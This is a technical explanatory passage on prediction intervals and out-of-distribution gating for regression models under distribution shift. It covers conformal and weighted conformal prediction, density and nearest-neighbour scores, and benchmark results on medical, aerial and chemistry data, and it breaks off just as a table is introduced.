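
None of the five methods reached the nominal 90% coverage on any real dataset. They came closest on BrainTumourPixels (87% to 89%) and AssetWealth (82% to 87%), where the shifts are probably mild. Coverage was 60% to 80% on VentricularVolume (heart images), 71% to 82% on SkinLesionPixels, 64% to 81% on AerialBuildingPixels and 55% to 84% on HistologyNucleiPixels (tissue images). Conformal prediction, the method best known for its guarantee, had the lowest coverage on the heart images and the highest on the tissue images, while the Gaussian ensemble had the reverse. Gustafsson and colleagues say it isn't clear why intervals of varying length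 do so badly on the tissue images.

The loss of coverage is also hard to predict from a description of the shift. Gustafsson and colleagues replaced the photographs of West Tyrol with photographs of Vienna, and then of Kitsap County in Washington State, which might seem closer to Austin and Chicago. Coverage showed no clear trend. The increase in average prediction error from validation to test images was a better guide. Coverage was generally worse when this increase was larger, with the tissue images as the main exception. But computing the increase requires true values for the test images.

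### Coverage with a gate

The next table shows how gates affected the single Gaussian network's coverage. Each entry gives coverage on the answered inputs, with the prediction rate in brackets. A gate does not change the intervals, so it can affect coverage only by determining which inputs are answered.

| Dataset | No gate | Mixture density | Nearest neighbours | Predicted variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
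| Cells-Tails | 54% | 89% (54%) | 86% (57%) | 69% (69%) |
| Cells-Gap | 66% | 89% (49%) | 87% (54%) | 65% (97%) |
| ChairAngle-Tails | 62% | 90% (66%) | 86% (70%) | 65% (92%) |
| ChairAngle-Gap | 69% | 91% (65%) | 91% (67%) | 69% (98%) |
| AssetWealth | 84% | 85% (94%) | 85% (93%) | 85% (93%) |
| VentricularVolume | 73% | 75% (71%) | 74% (91%) | 75% (69%) |
| BrainTumourPixels | 87% | 88% (97%) | 89% (95%) | 88% (98%) |
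| SkinLesionPixels | 80% | 82% (85%) | 81% (93%) | 80% (78%) |
| HistologyNucleiPixels | 59% | 60% (91%) | 61% (85%) | 59% (99.9%) |
| AerialBuildingPixels | 70% | 77% (65%) | 65% (84%) | 73% (71%) |

On the synthetic data, the mixture gate worked almost exactly as intended. On Cells-Tails, it raised coverage from 54% to 89% while accepting 54% of the inputs. The prediction rates were also about right. Two thirds of the chair angles lie inside the training range, and the gate accepted 97% of chairs when there was no shift, so a perfect gate would accept about 65% of the shifted chairs. The actual rates were 65% and 66%.

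On the real data, the same gate improved coverage very little. It rejected 29% of the heart images but raised coverage only from 73% to 75%. A gate that rejected only images whose intervals miss the true value could have reached 90% by rejecting 19% of the heart images. On the tissue images, coverage without a gate was 31 points below nominal, yet the gate passed 91% of the images, only slightly fewer than it would pass with no shift. The largest gain was on the aerial photographs, where coverage rose from 70% to 77% after the gate rejected about a third of them.

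The gate also did not raise coverage when the intervals were better to begin with. The Gaussian ensemble had 80% coverage on the heart images without a gate. The mixture gate rejected 35% of the images, and coverage on the rest was still 80%.

Gustafsson and colleagues could not explain why the gates worked on synthetic images but not on real ones. They suggest that real images may need better density models than these simple ones fitted to features.

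### Coverage on the rejected inputs

A gate is useful if the intervals it suppresses would have been worse than the ones it lets through. Gustafsson and colleagues don't report coverage on the rejected inputs, but it follows from the figures they do report. Overall coverage is an average of coverage on answered and rejected inputs, weighted by their shares, so

coverage when rejected = (overall coverage − prediction rate × coverage when answered) / (1 − prediction rate)

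For the mixture gate on Cells-Tails, this gives (0.544 − 0.537 × 0.890) / 0.463, or about 14%, so the intervals missed for about 86% of the rejected images. The same calculation for the heart images gives (0.731 − 0.708 × 0.752) / 0.292, or about 68%. Rejecting images at random would have given about 73% coverage among both accepted and rejected images, so this gate was only slightly better than random.

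The next table has these results and a few others. Its last column shows the share of the network's misses that were among the rejected inputs. If the gate rejected inputs at random, that share would equal the share of all inputs rejected.

| Dataset and gate | Inputs rejected | Coverage when answered | Coverage when rejected | Misses caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells-Tails, mixture density | 46% | 89% | 14% | 87% |
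| AerialBuildingPixels, mixture density | 35% | 77% | 57% | 49% |
| SkinLesionPixels, mixture density | 15% | 82% | 66% | 25% |
| VentricularVolume, mixture density | 29% | 75% | 68% | 35% |
| VentricularVolume, ensemble disagreement | 31% | 76% | 87% | 21% |
| AerialBuildingPixels, nearest neighbours | 16% | 65% | 94.5% | 3% |

These are our own calculations, and they are approximate because the formula is exact for a single network, while the published figures are averages over five networks or ensembles. Judging by the spread between those five, the error in the coverage of rejected inputs is at most about two percentage points for the nearest-neighbour gate on aerial photographs, and under half a point for Cells-Tails and the hearts.

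In the last row, the gate lowered coverage on the photographs it kept, because the ones it rejected had coverage of about 94.5%, well above the 70% for the whole dataset. It kept nearly all of the photographs whose true values fell outside the network's intervals. The rejected photographs may well have looked unlike those of Austin and Chicago, but the network's intervals for them were fine.

### Why predicted variance makes a poor gate

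Using the network's own predicted variance as the score did little for coverage in the benchmark, even though that variance is meant to be large where errors are large. On Cells-Gap and ChairAngle-Gap it rejected only 2% to 3% of the inputs, and the formula above puts coverage on the rejected inputs at about 95% and 86%, better than on the inputs it answered. Ensemble disagreement also rejected inputs with better coverage on the heart images, where coverage fell from 80% without a gate to 76% with one. According to a 2020 result that Rubi and Katz cite, thresholding the true conditional variance is optimal for a rule that either predicts a number or abstains, and is penalized by the squared error when it predicts.

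A likely reason is that the variance also sets the length of the interval. An input with high variance gets a long interval, which may well contain the true value even if the prediction is poor. Rejecting such inputs removes the long intervals and leaves the short ones, some of which miss the true value.

Rubi and Katz measured this effect on 18 tabular datasets. Interval length predicted large errors fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.72, but its AUROC for predicting whether the interval missed the true value was only 0.38. Random guessing would score 0.5, so longer intervals missed less often than shorter ones. The intervals came from a different training method, so the exact figures may not apply to Gaussian networks, but the direction matches the heart result.

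Rubi and Katz train gates together with the intervals. They train one gate to reject inputs whose intervals are likely to miss the true value, and another to reject inputs whose predicted value is likely to be far from it. The system answers only if an input passes both gates. They compared learned gating with rejection by interval length on the same intervals, using a score that penalises both length and misses. Learned gating did better on all 18 datasets, and its median improvement was 87% of what a perfect selector would have achieved.

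This is encouraging for familiar data, but Rubi and Katz assume that all data come from one distribution, and the gates learn from misses on training data. If the distribution shifts, intervals may miss for reasons that never occurred in training, and the method doesn't ensure that the gates would detect these misses.

### Other settings of the gate

The poor results on real images persisted when Gustafsson and colleagues repeated most of the evaluation with 80% and 95% intervals, so an unlucky choice of settings probably does not explain them. With 95% intervals, the mixture gate raised coverage from 59% to 94% on Cells-Tails, but only from 84% to 85% on the heart images. With 80% intervals, coverage rose from 47% to 79% on Cells-Tails and from 59% to 61% on the heart images.

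Changing the number of Gaussians in the mixture also made little difference to coverage on the heart images. With two, four and eight components, the gate rejected 21%, 29% and 34% of the images, but coverage stayed at about 75%.

Such choices usually matter little, but the aerial photographs are an exception. Using eight components instead of four raised coverage on them from 77% to 85% and slightly lowered the prediction rate. For the nearest-neighbour gate, replacing cosine similarity with ordinary distance raised coverage from 65% to 82% and lowered the prediction rate from 84% to 64%. Coverage on the rejected photographs works out to about 49% with ordinary distance, compared with 94.5% with cosine similarity. The networks, intervals and feature vectors were the same, so changing the distance alone turned a harmful gate into a useful one. Cosine similarity ignores the length of the feature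 vectors, which apparently helped to identify the photographs with bad intervals.

This weakens the case that tuning can't help, but users still can't know in advance which setting to choose. On the tissue images and brain scans, cosine similarity did slightly better than ordinary distance. To find out which works at a new location, a user would need true values from that location, and with enough of those they could recalibrate the intervals directly. Even the best setting left coverage on the aerial photographs five points short.

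Spectral normalisation is harder to judge because it requires training new networks, which changes the intervals as well as the gate. With it, the mixture gate's coverage was 82% instead of 77% on the aerial photographs, 66% instead of 60% on the tissue images, and 73% instead of 75% on the heart images. Results on the aerial and tissue images have a standard deviation of 4 to 10 points between trained networks, so those two differences could easily be chance.

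### Abstention in weighted conformal prediction

Weighted conformal prediction is an alternative to a gate with a fixed threshold. It gives more weight to calibration points that resemble the new data, and it abstains without a separate score. The new point also gets a weight, and because its error is unknown, the method treats that error as infinite. A 95% interval can therefore be finite only if the new point has at most 5% of the total weight. When all weights are equal, this requires at least nineteen residuals. When the new point is unlike nearly all of the calibration data, its weight exceeds 5% and the interval becomes infinite, which Lawal and colleagues count as an abstention.

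They tested this on their seven engineering datasets with 95% intervals. They estimated the weights by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, which requires a batch of unlabelled inputs from the new setting. The method worked well under mild shifts, where old and new data overlap. On the six datasets where the weights can in principle be computed exactly, coverage on the answered points averaged 95%, compared with 91% for the same intervals without weights.

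The drawback was that the method abstained often on the small datasets, on up to 76% of points for one on the drag of yacht hulls. After weighting, only a few calibration points count for much, so a small dataset has too few for a finite interval. Poor estimates of the weights don't explain the abstentions, since the method abstained slightly more often with the exact weights (28% of points on average, against 26% with estimated weights).

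Under hard shifts, the method abstained on 85% of points on average. On three of the datasets it never answered at all. The other four give a mixed picture:

- For concrete older than any in the training data, it answered 3% of points and had 67% coverage. That is only about eight points per run, so the figure is rough.
- For a power plant on days hotter than any in the training data, it answered 5% and had 93% coverage.
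- For jet engines with a new type of fault, it answered 63% and had 97% coverage.
- For the air-quality sensor in winter, it answered 32% and had 95% coverage.

The theory doesn't explain the apparent successes on the engine and sensor data. In both cases the relation between inputs and target changes, and weights computed from inputs cannot correct for that. On the concrete and power-plant data, refusing to predict for nearly every input is appropriate because the calibration data contain no information about the new region. This is safe, but it leaves an engineer who needs a prediction without one.

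### Whether larger networks would help

ResNet34 is old and small by 2026 standards, and Gustafsson and colleagues left stronger backbones to future work. A network pretrained on millions of images might have features that separate difficult inputs from easy ones, but no one appears to have published a rerun of the gated benchmark with such a network. *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) reused some of the benchmark's images, but it also used ResNet34.

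Ungated intervals still fail in recent work. *SteelAgent* (2026) predicted the tensile strength of steel with decision trees and 90% conformalised quantile intervals. When the test data came from a source absent from training, coverage was about 38%, which is 52.4 percentage points below nominal. This is worse than any result in the 2023 benchmark, although the model and data are very different.

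The evidence on gates for large pretrained networks is indirect. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) studied foundation models for satellite images, which are large networks trained on broad data for many tasks, and withheld the 10% of predictions in which a model was least confident. On clean images, confidence was related to correctness. As the images became more degraded, for example by cloud or motion blur, the gain in accuracy from withholding fell to zero, and for the most overconfident models it became negative. Because the gate used the model's own confidence and the measure was accuracy, the result is more relevant to variance gates than to feature scores. But it shows that pretraining at scale doesn't by itself make a model's uncertainty a good basis for withholding predictions.

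*Evaluating Computational Pathology Foundation Models for Prostate Cancer Grading under Distribution Shifts* (Gustafsson and Rantalainen, 2024) is more closely related to feature scores. It takes features from eleven foundation models for tissue images, some pretrained on more than a million slides, and uses them without further training to grade prostate biopsies from 0 to 5. Agreement with the true grades is measured by weighted kappa, which is 1 when perfect and 0 when no better than chance. One model, UNI, scored 0.89 when the training and test data came from the same mix of two hospitals, but 0.25 when the training slides came from Radboud in the Netherlands and the test slides from Karolinska in Sweden. All the other models also got much worse under this shift, and newer versions with at least twice as much pretraining data showed only modest and inconsistent improvement.

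Gustafsson and Rantalainen also plotted the features in two dimensions. For every model, the slides from the two hospitals formed separate clusters, while slides with different grades overlapped considerably. They did not test intervals or gates, but the plots suggest how a feature score would behave with these models. It would probably flag nearly every Swedish slide as unfamiliar, a better detection rate than the scores achieved on the tissue images of the 2023 benchmark. A gate would then reject almost all of these slides, which would prevent many wrong grades. But it would not pick out the slides that the model could still grade correctly, and the Swedish hospital would get hardly any predictions.

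## Turning a score into the width of an interval

A gate gives the cardiologist no answer for the images it rejects. The alternative is to answer for every image, with an interval that widens as the score rises. A gate only compares scores with a threshold, so it uses only their order. Setting an interval also requires converting each score into a width, such as deciding how many millilitres wide the interval should be when the nearest-neighbour distance is 4.1.

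Suppose every calibration image has a score of 1, and 90% of the errors on those images are at most 4 ml. If the width is proportional to the score, a new image with a score of 3 gets an interval of ±12 ml. Using the square of the score instead would give ±36 ml, and using the square root would give ±6.9 ml. Both keep the images in the same order, so the AUROC is the same in all three cases. All three rules give ±4 ml for the calibration images, so those images can't be used to tell which rule is right, or whether any of them is.

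### Fitting a Gaussian to the errors

Chemists ran into this problem early, because they often use a network on molecules unlike those it was trained on. Janet, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *A quantitative uncertainty metric controls error in neural network-driven chemical discovery*, used the distance from a new molecule's feature vector to the nearest ones in the training set, which they call the distance in latent space. To convert this latent distance d into units of the prediction, they assumed that errors at distance d follow a Gaussian with mean zero and variance

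σ²(d) = σ₁² + d · σ₂²

Here σ₁² is the variance at distance zero, and σ₂² is the variance that each further unit of distance adds. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the network and store the feature vectors of the training molecules.
2. For a small set of molecules with known true values, compute the prediction error and the latent distance.
3. Find the σ₁ and σ₂ that make those errors most likely.
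4. For a new molecule, compute d and read off σ(d).

With σ₁² = 9 and σ₂² = 16, a molecule at distance 1 has a standard deviation of √25 = 5, so its 90% interval is ±8.2. At distance 10, the standard deviation is √169 = 13 and the interval is ±21.4. The interval is only 2.6 times as wide at ten times the distance because width grows roughly with the square root of distance.

Janet and colleagues tried this on a network that predicts the energy difference between two electron arrangements in metal complexes. The network had been trained on 1,901 complexes, and they tested it on 116 others chosen to be different. The average error was 8.6 kcal/mol, compared with 1.5 on the training data. The error was within one standard deviation for 77% of the test complexes and within two for 92%. If the errors were Gaussian, these figures would be 68% and 95%. For an ensemble of ten networks, they were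 only 44% and 77%.

The latent distance and the ensemble's standard deviation correlated about equally well with the size of the errors, so the large difference in coverage came from their scale. However, Janet and colleagues fitted σ₁ and σ₂ to about 20 of the 116 test complexes but didn't rescale the ensemble's standard deviation. The latent-distance intervals were therefore calibrated with true values from the shifted data, which an ordinary calibration set doesn't provide.

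### Dividing errors by the score

Conformal calibration can set the scale without assuming a Gaussian. The procedure is the one for constant-width intervals, except that each calibration error is divided by the score before sorting. Take the ten heart patients from the earlier example and give them made-up scores:

| Error (ml) | 4 | 9 | 1 | 17 | 6 | 3 | 12 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
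| Score | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Error ÷ score | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4.25 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |

The required rank for a 90% interval is still the tenth, so q is 4.25. A new patient with score s gets an interval of the prediction ± 4.25 × s, which is ±4.25 ml at a score of 1 and ±17 ml at a score of 4. Constant-width calibration gave every patient ±17 ml.

The coverage guarantee still holds, as it did for division by the network's σ. It holds for any positive score that doesn't depend on the calibration data, even one from a random number generator, so correct coverage on familiar data is no evidence that the score is good. A bad score shows up in the length of the intervals instead. *Adaptive Individual Uncertainty under Out-Of-Distribution Shift with Expert-Routed Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that the benefit of scaling depends on whether the score captures how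 errors vary between inputs.

Dividing by the score also requires a meaningful zero, which a log density lacks. If there are two features and a change of units makes every value ten times larger, every mixture-density score rises by 2 · log 10 ≈ 4.6. Scores of 1 and 3 become 5.6 and 7.6, so the second interval is now 1.4 times as long as the first instead of three times, although the images are the same. A single factor can bring the score to the size of the errors, but it can't correct for an arbitrary added constant. Tan, Dietschreit and Gómez-Bombarelli (2024), in *Enhanced sampling of robust molecular datasets with uncertainty-based collective variables*, rescaled a mixture-density score with a single factor, using 100 calibration points, but they used the result mainly to pick new training data, where the constant matters less.

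*Robust and Scalable Uncertainty Estimation with Conformal Prediction for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (Hu, Musielewicz and colleagues, 2022) is the fullest test of the method with latent distance. An interatomic potential is a model that computes the energy of a group of atoms from their positions. The score was the mean distance to the nearest training vectors, usually ten. Hu and colleagues used three datasets: 211,000 snapshots from a simulation of one aspirin molecule, the 130,000 small organic molecules of QM9, and OC20, which contains molecules on catalyst surfaces.

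The next table shows their coverage results for QM9, with calibration and test molecules from the same source. "Input distance" is the distance between the molecules' descriptions before the network processes them.

| Method | Coverage at nominal 68% | Coverage at nominal 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of four networks | 55% | 83% |
| Four networks with dropout (random units switched off) | 50% | 77% |
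| Gaussian fit, input distance | 90% | 98% |
| Gaussian fit, latent distance | 78% | 97% |
| Conformal, input distance | 66% | 95% |
| Conformal, latent distance | 65% | 95% |

On aspirin, the Gaussian fit did about as well as conformal calibration because the errors were close to Gaussian. On OC20, the Gaussian fit did worse, while the conformal intervals remained well calibrated for two pretrained networks. Changing the number of neighbours, the size of the calibration set or the amount of training data moved coverage by at most about three percentage points.

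The theory predicts most of this. The ensemble and dropout intervals had no conformal step, though Hu and colleagues point out that one would work for them too. Only the comparison between the two conformal methods is informative about the scores. At a nominal level of 68%, their intervals were about equally long (44 meV for both latent distance and input distance, on the paper's measure of length). At 99%, the intervals were shorter for latent distance (147 meV) than for input distance (202 meV), because large errors were rarer at small latent distances. None of the six methods used constant-width conformal intervals, so the results don't show how much scaling the width with a distance helps.

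The method needs no retraining, but searching for neighbours takes time. With a million stored training vectors, computing the distance for the larger OC20 network took about seven times as long as making the prediction.

### Building density into the network

A third option is to make the score part of the network's predicted variance. Bui and Liu (2024), in *Density-Regression*, did this with the density p(z) of the feature vector z. With a Gaussian output, their formula for the variance simplifies to

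σ²(x) = 1 / (2 · p(z) · exp(a(z)))

where a(z) is a learned linear function of the features. If the density is 100 times lower and a(z) stays the same, the standard deviation is ten times larger. The density cancels out of the formula for the mean, so it affects the predicted value only through training, which has three stages:

1. Train the whole network as an ordinary Gaussian network, without the density.
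2. Freeze the layers that produce the features, and fit a density model to the training features. Bui and Liu used a normalising flow, a network that transforms a simple distribution into a complicated one.
3. Put the density into the formula and retrain only the final layer.

Bui and Liu prove that the variance increases with the features' distance from the training data and goes to infinity as that distance does. They call this property distance awareness and describe it as a necessary condition for good uncertainty under shift. The condition is weak, since the rules that gave ±6.9, ±12 and ±36 ml all satisfy it.

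The method was tested on depth estimation, where a network predicts the distance to each point in a photograph. The network was trained on indoor scenes, and one test set contained outdoor driving scenes. The calibration error is the sum of squared gaps between each nominal level and the share of true values below the predicted quantile for that level. It was 0.08 indoors and 20.7 outdoors. Both figures were the lowest of the six methods compared, but the outdoor error was still about 250 times the indoor one.

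### Recent tests in chemistry and materials

Interatomic potentials have since grown into foundation models that cover much of the periodic table. Training several of them for an ensemble takes a lot of compute, so researchers have remained interested in latent distances. Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026), in *A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials*, compute a Mahalanobis distance from each atom's features to the nearest cluster of training features. They divide it by a threshold near the high end of the training distances, so that a grade above 1 means "outside the training data". They call this calibration, but it doesn't use prediction errors or give the grade units of force.

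The grade ranks errors fairly well. After averaging over neighbouring atoms, its rank correlation with the force error was 0.50 on held-out data from the training source and 0.62 on a different dataset. With the same averaging, the correlations for an ensemble of three networks were 0.69 and 0.80.

One of their comparisons shows how little a ranking says about scale. With features that had not been normalised, the correlation on the second dataset was slightly higher, at 0.65, but the grades went up to 10¹⁸. With normalised features the maximum was about 10⁴. Any interval proportional to the first grade would be absurd for some atoms, even though it ranks errors better. (Lysogorskiy and colleagues chose the normalised features, partly because the others also failed to flag atoms that had been pulled far apart.)

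A single conformal factor can't improve a ranking, since it multiplies every width by the same number. Ho, Ortner and Wang (2026) saw this on lithium chloride in *Flexible uncertainty calibration for machine-learned interatomic potentials*. Their uncertainty estimate, based on a network's final features, had a rank correlation with the force error of 0.386 both before and after conformal calibration. They then trained a small network to choose a different factor for each atom's surroundings, which raised the correlation to 0.589.

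The learned factor raised the ordinary correlation between uncertainty and error from 0.347 to 0.677 on catalyst surfaces containing platinum, after calibration on surfaces without it. This suggests that some of what was learned carries over to new surfaces. But a correlation doesn't show whether the intervals kept their nominal coverage. The usual conformal guarantee also no longer applies directly, because the factor is itself fitted to the calibration errors.

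In *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Mehdi, Cho and Isayev (2026) call predicting the size of the error "overly ambitious". They instead train a classifier on a potential's features to predict only whether the error is likely to be above or below 1.64 kcal/mol. On 3.76 million held-out molecules, it was right 72% of the time, compared with 60% for always answering "below". For the 24% of molecules where it was at least 90% confident, it was right 93% of the time. This is useful, but it is another gate and gives no interval. The classifier also learns from known errors, and Lysogorskiy and colleagues caution that such predictors need separate testing outside their training data.

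### Beyond the calibration range

All of these constructions fit a link between score and error to whatever data are available. High scores are rare in a calibration set drawn from familiar data, so they have little influence on the fit. With 1,000 calibration images and a 90% interval, q has 99 ratios above it. The ten images with the highest scores could all be among those 99, and the guarantee would still hold. Unfamiliar inputs score above the highest calibration score, where there are no data to fit and the width depends entirely on the formula someone chose.

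Hu and colleagues trained a potential on QM9 molecules without fluorine, calibrated it on other molecules without fluorine, and then applied it to the QM9 molecules that contain fluorine. The 90% intervals covered 26% of the true energies.

The mean latent distance was 3.78 for molecules without fluorine and 13.85 for those with it. Since each interval is q times the distance, the intervals on fluorine molecules were on average 3.7 times as long, but this was still far too short for 90% coverage. If Hu and colleagues had used the squared distance, an interval at 13.85 would have been about 13 times as long as one at 3.78. Coverage might then have come closer to 90%, or overshot it. Calibration would have given about 90% coverage on fluorine-free molecules with either rule, so they couldn't have used it to choose between the two.

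The depth estimates of Bui and Liu show a similar pattern. If Gaussian predictions are calibrated, the average predicted variance should equal the average squared error. Indoors, the square roots of these averages were close, at 0.038 for the predicted variance and 0.036 for the squared error. Outdoors, they were 0.136 and 0.360, so the predicted uncertainty grew 3.6 times while the error grew about ten times.

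The order of the errors can also become unreliable at this point. In tests by Lysogorskiy and colleagues, the median force error rose with the grade over a range that included 99.96% of atoms in the held-out data but only 83% of those in the different dataset.

Hu and colleagues suggest an "ad hoc remedy" of flagging molecules whose distance exceeds the 90% quantile of the calibration distances. This separated most fluorine molecules from the rest, but they warn that a suitable cutoff may be hard to choose in advance. Flagging molecules also means going back to withholding predictions, or at least intervals.

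A better solution, where it is affordable, is to measure some true values in the new setting. Srivastava and Kassetty (2026) tested this in *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*. They predicted how readily compounds dissolve in fat rather than water, using conformalised quantile intervals instead of a latent distance, and tested on compounds whose core structures were absent from training. Their 90% intervals covered 84.1% of the true values when calibrated on compounds with familiar cores, and 90.4% when calibrated on 428 compounds with new cores. The model and test compounds were the same in both cases, and the second set of intervals was only about 15% longer.

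### Weighting the calibration errors

Weighted conformal prediction needs no true values from the new setting, as long as only the inputs have changed. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, replace the OOD score with a density ratio:

w(x) = density of x in the new data / density of x in the calibration data

Unlike a latent distance, this number has an absolute meaning. If w(x) = 4, inputs like x are four times as common in the new data. The calibration errors and the new input then get weights in proportion to w:

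pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / (Σⱼ w(xⱼ) + w(x)),  p_new = w(x) / (Σⱼ w(xⱼ) + w(x))

The method sorts the errors and adds up their weights, starting with the smallest error. The interval's half-width is the error at which the sum first reaches 1 − α. The method treats the new input's error as infinite, so it adds that input's weight, p_new, last.

In the earlier example of the two clinics, 80% of patients at the old clinic have normal hearts and 20% have enlarged ones. At the new clinic, 20% have normal hearts and 80% have enlarged ones. So w is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for a normal heart and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for an enlarged one. Suppose the calibration set has 80 normal hearts, all with errors below 10 ml, and 20 enlarged hearts with errors of 11, 12, and so on up to 30 ml.

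- **Without weights:** the required rank is 91. The 80 normal hearts come first, so this is the 11th enlarged heart, and the interval is ±21 ml. At the new clinic it would cover nearly all normal hearts but only 11/21, or 52%, of enlarged ones. Average coverage would be about 62%.
- **With weights, for a new patient with an enlarged heart:** the calibration weights add up to 80 × 0.25 + 20 × 4 = 100, and the new patient adds 4. The sum has to reach 90% of 104, which is 93.6. The normal hearts contribute 20 and each enlarged heart 4, so it takes 19 enlarged hearts to get there. The interval is ±29 ml.
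- **With weights, for a new patient with a normal heart:** the total is 100.25, and the same calculation gives ±28 ml.

Coverage at the new clinic is now about 92%. But the patient with a normal heart gets almost as long an interval as the one with an enlarged heart. The weights correct average coverage across the new clinic's patients but don't by themselves make intervals longer for unusual inputs. To do both, one can divide the errors by a score before applying the weights, since the theorem allows any such score.

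If the ratio is known, coverage is again guaranteed to be at least 1 − α. The argument is similar to the one for ordinary conformal prediction. If we saw all n + 1 patients without knowing which one came from the new clinic, each would be equally likely to be the new one under exchangeability. Here, the chance is proportional to w, because w measures how much more typical a patient is of the new clinic than of the old. The weighted list of errors is therefore the correct distribution for the new error. We only need to know w up to a constant factor, which cancels out of the weights. However, coverage has no general upper limit close to 90%, because a single error can carry a large weight and cause a big jump in the sum.

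A small calibration set can make the interval infinite. Suppose it has only ten patients, eight with normal hearts and two with enlarged ones. Their weights add up to 8 × 0.25 + 2 × 4 = 10. A new patient with an enlarged heart adds 4, so p_new is 4/14, or 29%. The ten known errors carry the other 71% of the weight, which is less than the 90% needed for a finite interval. An infinite interval is reasonable here because only two of the errors come from enlarged hearts, and a third could easily be larger than both.

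For the fluorine molecules, reweighting can't justify any finite interval, because nothing in the calibration set contained fluorine and the ratio is infinite.

When the ratio is unknown, Tibshirani and colleagues estimate it with a classifier that tells old inputs from new ones, and Lawal and colleagues later did the same. If the classifier gives x a probability p̂ of being new, the estimated weight is p̂/(1 − p̂).

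They tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, each described by five numbers. They created a shift by resampling the test data with a known formula, so that the true weights were available for comparison. Average coverage of 90% intervals over 5,000 repetitions was:

| Test data and method | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| No shift, no weights | 90.2% |
| Shift, no weights | 82.2% |
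| Shift, true weights | 90.8% |
| Shift, weights estimated by logistic regression | 91.0% |
| Shift, weights estimated by random forests | 91.0% |

Coverage varied more between repetitions with weights than without, because a few heavily weighted errors determine the result. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is (Σw)² / Σw². For the 100 heart patients above, this is 100²/325, or about 31.

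A similar method for label shift uses weights based on how common each target value is in the new data. *Conformal Prediction for Molecular Properties under Label Shift* (2026) applies it to a pretrained chemical language model and reports more robust coverage than without weights.

Five input variables and an artificial shift are favourable conditions for weighting. In the engineering tests described earlier, weighting worked under mild shifts but returned mostly infinite intervals under hard ones. Images are likely to be harder still, because density ratios are difficult to estimate in high dimensions. The plots of prostate slides from the Netherlands and Sweden suggest that a classifier could easily tell two hospitals apart. If so, it would give the old slides weights near zero and the new ones very large weights. Nearly every interval would then be infinite, even for slides that differ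 only in staining and that the network could grade well.

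## Why unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions come apart

Gates and distance-based intervals both assume that predictions get worse as inputs become less familiar. This is often true on average, but a single prediction can be right or wrong whether or not its input is familiar. The table gives an example of each combination for a network trained at one hospital on hearts of up to 70 ml.

| | Interval contains the true volume | Interval misses the true volume |
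|---|---|---|
| **Familiar image** | An ordinary image of a 60 ml heart | An ordinary image, measured after the hospital changed its tracing convention |
| **Unfamiliar image** | A 60 ml heart on a new scanner that makes images brighter | A 110 ml heart |

OOD scores work as intended for the ordinary 60 ml heart and the 110 ml heart. With the brighter scanner, a gate withholds a good prediction, and a distance-based interval is wider than necessary. With the new convention, the gate accepts an interval that doesn't contain the true value.

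Many changes in an image's appearance do not harm predictions, partly because researchers work to prevent it. Li and colleagues point out that researchers design networks and alter training images to keep predictions the same when, for example, an object moves within the picture. In the 2023 benchmark, one gate rejected aerial photographs whose prediction intervals were better than those of the photographs it kept.

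A changed relation between input and target is worse, because no score computed from inputs can detect it. Suppose the new convention adds 15% to every volume. An image with an old volume of 66 ml and an interval from 47 to 73 ml now has a true volume of 75.9 ml, which is outside the interval. But the image hasn't changed, so its score hasn't either. This applies even to the score of Raonić and colleagues, which uses the prediction, because the network computes the prediction from the image. The Italian air-quality sensor is a real example of such a changed relation.

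A 90% interval should miss the true value one time in ten, even on familiar inputs with no distribution shift. A gate therefore only has to remove the extra misses that the shift causes.

### Judging detectors by the errors they catch

Researchers first documented this mismatch for classifiers. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, defined a classifier's scope as the set of inputs it classifies correctly, and argued that a monitor should reject inputs outside this scope, whether or not they are OOD. Regression needs a looser definition, since a predicted number is almost never exactly right. A natural choice is the set of inputs for which the model's prediction interval contains the true value.

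They simulated a perfect OOD detector to find out how many errors it would miss. They tested classifiers that other researchers had trained on three sets of small images, using three kinds of OOD data: new classes, altered images (brighter, blurred or pixelated) and adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to cause errors. On new classes, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of errors. It missed the rest because they occurred on familiar images, which a perfect OOD detector accepts by definition. It caught a smaller share with altered and adversarial images, and it also rejected many correct predictions.

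With new classes, OOD detection never rejected a correct prediction, because a classifier can't predict a class that isn't among its outputs. OOD detection comes closest to error detection in this case. Regression has no real equivalent, because a heart of any size has a volume that the network may predict correctly.

It isn't clear when an input becomes unfamiliar. When Guérin and colleagues brightened test photographs in steps, one classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%, and any of these steps could count as the start of out-of-distribution data.

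Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared scores from several research fields by the error rate on answered inputs, averaged over all thresholds. The simplest score, the maximum softmax probability, did best overall. On new subtypes of known classes, a pretrained network had an average error rate of 10.5% with this score and 15.9% with Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis distance did slightly better (4.9% against 5.3%) when a network trained on house numbers received small photographs of animals and vehicles. OOD methods generally did best when the new images had nothing in common with the training images. Regression models have no softmax probabilities, and the closest counterpart, the predicted variance, worked poorly for choosing which inputs to answer in the 2023 benchmark.

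Some later work judges monitors by the model's errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) counts a monitor as good if it rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, regardless of where the inputs come from. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which covers camera-based aircraft landing, describes OOD detection as "at best, a rough proxy for actual model errors".

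Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured how well the feature density score of Mukhoti and colleagues separates wrong predictions from right ones as conditions change. They call this calibration, but it depends only on the order of the scores. Gustafsson and colleagues later adapted the score for regression. The table gives the AUROC on two sets of corrupted photographs and on simulated street scenes with varying light and weather, where the network labels every pixel.

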